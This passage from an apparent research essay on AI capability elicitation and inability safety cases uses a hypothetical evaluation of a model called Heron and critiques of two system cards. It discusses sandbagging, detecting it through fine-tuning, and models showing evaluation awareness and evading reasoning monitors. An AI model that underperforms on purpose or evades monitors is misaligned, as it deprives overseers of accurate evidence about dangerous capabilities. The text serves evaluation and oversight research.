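| The curve has levelled off, or a margin covers the rest | Scores at several token budgets, including some that the group couldn't afford | The score reaches the threshold at a price the group could pay | One score at a large token limit |
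| The model was trying | Training on a few correct solutions to similar tasks hardly changes the score | The same training raises the score sharply | The model never mentioned sandbagging |
| Later improvements will trigger a retest | Named triggers, with staff and money set aside | A trigger occurs and nobody tests | A promise to keep monitoring |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that testers explore freely on a handful of tasks, use 70% to 80% for tuning, and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. Larkfield follows this recommendation, splitting its 200 private tasks into 4, 146 and 50. The final score of 12 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%, so it is below the threshold, but not by much.

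The threshold is harder to defend than the score. Goemans and colleagues warn that participants in a baseline experiment may have different motives and constraints from real attackers. They also point out that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Larkfield could address the second problem by letting an outside security firm choose the tasks, but it still could not run the baseline experiment on real attackers.

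Larkfield gives Heron the software the group could download and compares its own scaffold with two public ones. Larkfield also needs to check that it is testing the full model. The international network warns that companies hosting a model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in, which can lower its scores without a visible error. Testers can catch this by running a few tasks early and comparing the results with published scores.

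Heron solved 11 tasks (22%) with 50 million tokens per attempt and 12 (24%) with 100 million. If each doubling keeps adding two points, Heron needs eight more doublings to reach 40%, which means 25.6 billion tokens per attempt. At €1.20 per million tokens, one attempt would cost about €30,700, more than the group has. But if Heron had solved 10 tasks instead of 11 with 50 million tokens, the gain per doubling would be four points, and it would need only four more doublings, at about €1,900 per attempt. The claim that the group can't afford enough tokens therefore depends on the result of one task. Larkfield should repeat the runs before relying on that claim.

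**Whether Heron was trying.** Larkfield trains a copy of Heron on 20 correct solutions from the tuning set, and the copy solves 13 of the 50 test tasks. That is good evidence, since this kind of training is more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Searching the transcripts for sandbagging would provide weaker evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic's search for Claude Opus 4.6 used 1,000 transcripts drawn from four versions of the model and graded by another Claude model. If each version contributed a quarter, finding nothing would put the final version's rate of recognisable sandbagging below about 1.2%, rather than the 0.3% if all 1,000 had come from that version. A grader from the same family might also share the tested model's blind spots.

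Larkfield adopts the triggers for retesting suggested by the AI Security Institute, such as a new agent framework, and adds one for token prices. If prices halve, the attempt that cost €30,700 will cost about €15,400, which the group will be able to afford.

### How doubt accumulates

An argument can be shaky even when each of its claims looks reasonably safe. If four independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66% (0.9⁴). With six claims, it is 53%. To be 90% sure of all six, Larkfield would need to be about 98% sure of each. Goemans and colleagues treated claims as either true or false and suggested that later work attach probabilities to them.

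The 66% measures how far readers can rely on the argument as written, not the probability that the model is safe. If Larkfield's scaffold is poor, its argument fails, but Heron may still be unable to carry out the attack. A generous margin in one place can also make up for a weakness in another.

Such claims are seldom independent. If four claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 60%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if all four are always false together. A shared cause usually puts it between 66%, the figure for independent claims, and 90%. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the testers rushed their work, with each claim having a 40% chance of being true if they did and about a 96% chance if they didn't. Each claim would still have a 90% chance of being true overall, but the chance that all four are true would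 rise to about 75%.

When the claims are not independent, a reviewer who finds one mistake should reopen the whole argument, even if the testers quickly correct it. If the claims were independent, an error in the tools would leave confidence in each of the other three at 90%. In the example with rushed testers, the same error makes it more likely that the team rushed, so confidence in each of the other claims falls to about 62%.

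Some of the evidence is also connected, so a single fault can make several pieces of it look reassuring at once. Larkfield would expect a flat curve if Heron had reached its limit, but also if the scaffold kept losing Heron's notes or if Heron was sandbagging. The curve therefore supports the claim of inability only once Larkfield has good evidence that the scaffold works and that Heron was trying.

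### Evidence that the testers worked carefully

A reviewer who can't repeat the tests can still examine how the testers worked. UK AISI spent two months standardising its own elicitation experiments and drew up a checklist with three aims:

- **Scientific rigour.** Researchers choose a suitable baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test data from leaking into development.
- **Internal knowledge sharing.** They report results in a consistent format and include the methods that failed, so colleagues don't repeat them.
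- **Elicitation craftsmanship.** They find and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help.

UK AISI treats some elicitation practices, especially the more intuitive ones, as norms that are still developing. That seems right, since a reviewer can easily check whether a pilot study took place but would struggle to check whether anyone had exhausted the useful prompts. Records of failed attempts help, because a reader learns far more from "we tried 40 scaffold changes and three helped" than from the final scaffold alone.

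*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a more general protocol with six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluators pre-register their plan by putting it in a time-stamped repository before collecting any data. They can keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted reviewer. In the final report, they explain every departure from it.

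Elicitation is hard to plan this way because testers learn what to try next by watching the model fail. Larkfield couldn't list its prompts in advance, but it could register the Tallow group's budget, the task split, the 40% threshold and the stopping rule. It could also register which failures it would correct, since that choice can move a score across a threshold. If Larkfield later changed the group's budget from €20,000 to €5,000, it would have to explain why.

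Carro and colleagues borrow pre-registration from medicine and psychology, where researchers are tempted to report effects that aren't there and pre-registration tends to reduce false positives. Testers of dangerous capabilities face the opposite temptation, to overlook an ability the model has. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder for them to drop a high-scoring run, but it doesn't help them think of a better scaffold. Carro and colleagues have applied their protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, which shows that evaluators can fill it in but not that it makes their results more accurate.

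A good process also can't prove that a score is near the model's maximum, because testers can follow it exactly and still miss a technique that nobody on the team has thought of or that doesn't exist yet. ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, was a published procedure, but Astra scored far higher in a different harness. A careful process does make errors such as leaked answers, selective reporting and broken tools less likely. A bad process is therefore a strong reason to reject the argument, but a good one adds only modest support.

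### Ways to test the argument

The easiest test is whether further work still raises the score. Suppose Heron scored 12% on the tuning tasks after the first round of elicitation, then 18%, 22%, 23% and 23% after the next four. The gains are shrinking, and another round of the same kind would probably add little. But this test measures how quickly one team runs out of ideas. Variations on a prompt will eventually stop helping even if a different scaffold would double the score. Goemans and colleagues set a stricter ideal, that testers shouldn't stop while they know of any approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.

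A second team can supply ideas the first one lacked. It should get the same model, tools and budget, but it shouldn't see the first team's scaffold until it has finished its own. Larkfield can then run both scaffolds on the same fresh tasks. If the second team's scaffold does clearly better, the first score was too low, and Larkfield should use the higher one.

The overlap between the teams' findings can also be used to estimate how many improvements they all missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams find *a* and *b* useful improvements, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. If the teams find eight and six, with four in common, the estimate is 12. They have found ten of those, so about two remain. If they have only one in common, the estimate is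 48, of which they have found 13.

This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every improvement is equally easy to find. Two teams that read the same papers will find the same improvements, which makes the estimate too low. The calculation also ignores the size of each improvement, and one that both teams missed could matter more than all the others. Still, a small overlap is a clear sign that neither team was close to finished, and few tests of elicitation give a warning with so little effort.

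The results outsiders get after release are the hardest test for a developer to manipulate, provided that it makes a prediction first. Larkfield could publish a set of harmless tasks similar to the private ones and predict that nobody will beat its score by more than eight points within six months. An outside score above that margin would prove the prediction wrong. If no such score appeared, that would be weaker evidence that elicitation was thorough, because criminals don't publish their scaffolds and few honest users may have tried.

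Over time, checking such predictions against outcomes could show whether a developer that claims 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. If outsiders beat the margin after two of ten releases, the failure rate is 20%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Models and methods also change between releases, so an old record is an imperfect guide. But without any record, the probabilities in a safety case rest on little more than the developer's judgment of its own work.

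### Two system cards from November 2026

Developers argue for their decisions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Carro and colleagues complain that cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the company chose the tests it reports, or whether it ran others and left them out. Two recent cards contain good evidence for some claims in an inability argument, but also show where such arguments are most open to challenge.

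OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results supported the decision. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore cannot make an inability argument for cybersecurity, but it still needs one for biology, where it placed both models at High rather than Critical.

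Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several biology tests, which allow some of the supporting claims to be marked:

- **Supported: the model could not look up the answers.** In a test called Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results from seven academics who had not shared them publicly. That is good protection against leaked answers, though 21 results are too few for a precise score.
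- **Asserted: the tasks stand for the harm.** In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for computational biology. OpenAI wants to measure open-ended scientific creativity, which could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. It says it believes that novelty combined with strong performance is "a useful proxy for this capability".
- **In doubt: the model was trying.** thezvi notes that scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly and worries about sandbagging. The card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

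A small drop in a score can easily be due to chance, and a model that is aware of being evaluated doesn't necessarily underperform. But both the drop and the awareness make it harder to rely on monitoring alone. Results from training GPT-6.2 Astra on correct answers to the same kind of test would be much stronger evidence that it was trying.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 relies more on people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a description of an exercise in which expert teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks and graders scored their reports. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2, its second biology threshold, and thezvi agreed.

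The low feasibility scores support that conclusion, and experts working with the model resemble a skilled threat actor more closely than an automated test does. But the teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. If an attacker could fix those problems, some of the failures were spurious in METR's sense, and the 3 out of 10 may be too low. Repeating part of the exercise with the tools repaired would show how much the problems affected the score.

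Most participants also said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but a comparison group working without it would be better evidence than their own estimates. According to thezvi, it is unclear which higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, readers can't tell how large an elicitation gap would have changed the decision.

thezvi rejects a different conclusion in the card, that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross a threshold for speeding up AI research, because METR had just estimated that such research was moving about twice as fast inside Anthropic. The comparison isn't clean, because METR's estimate refers to another internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability. But an outside estimate like this is exactly the sort of defeater that a safety case should name in advance. If Anthropic had stated what degree of measured acceleration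 would overturn its claim, readers could have checked METR's figure against it.
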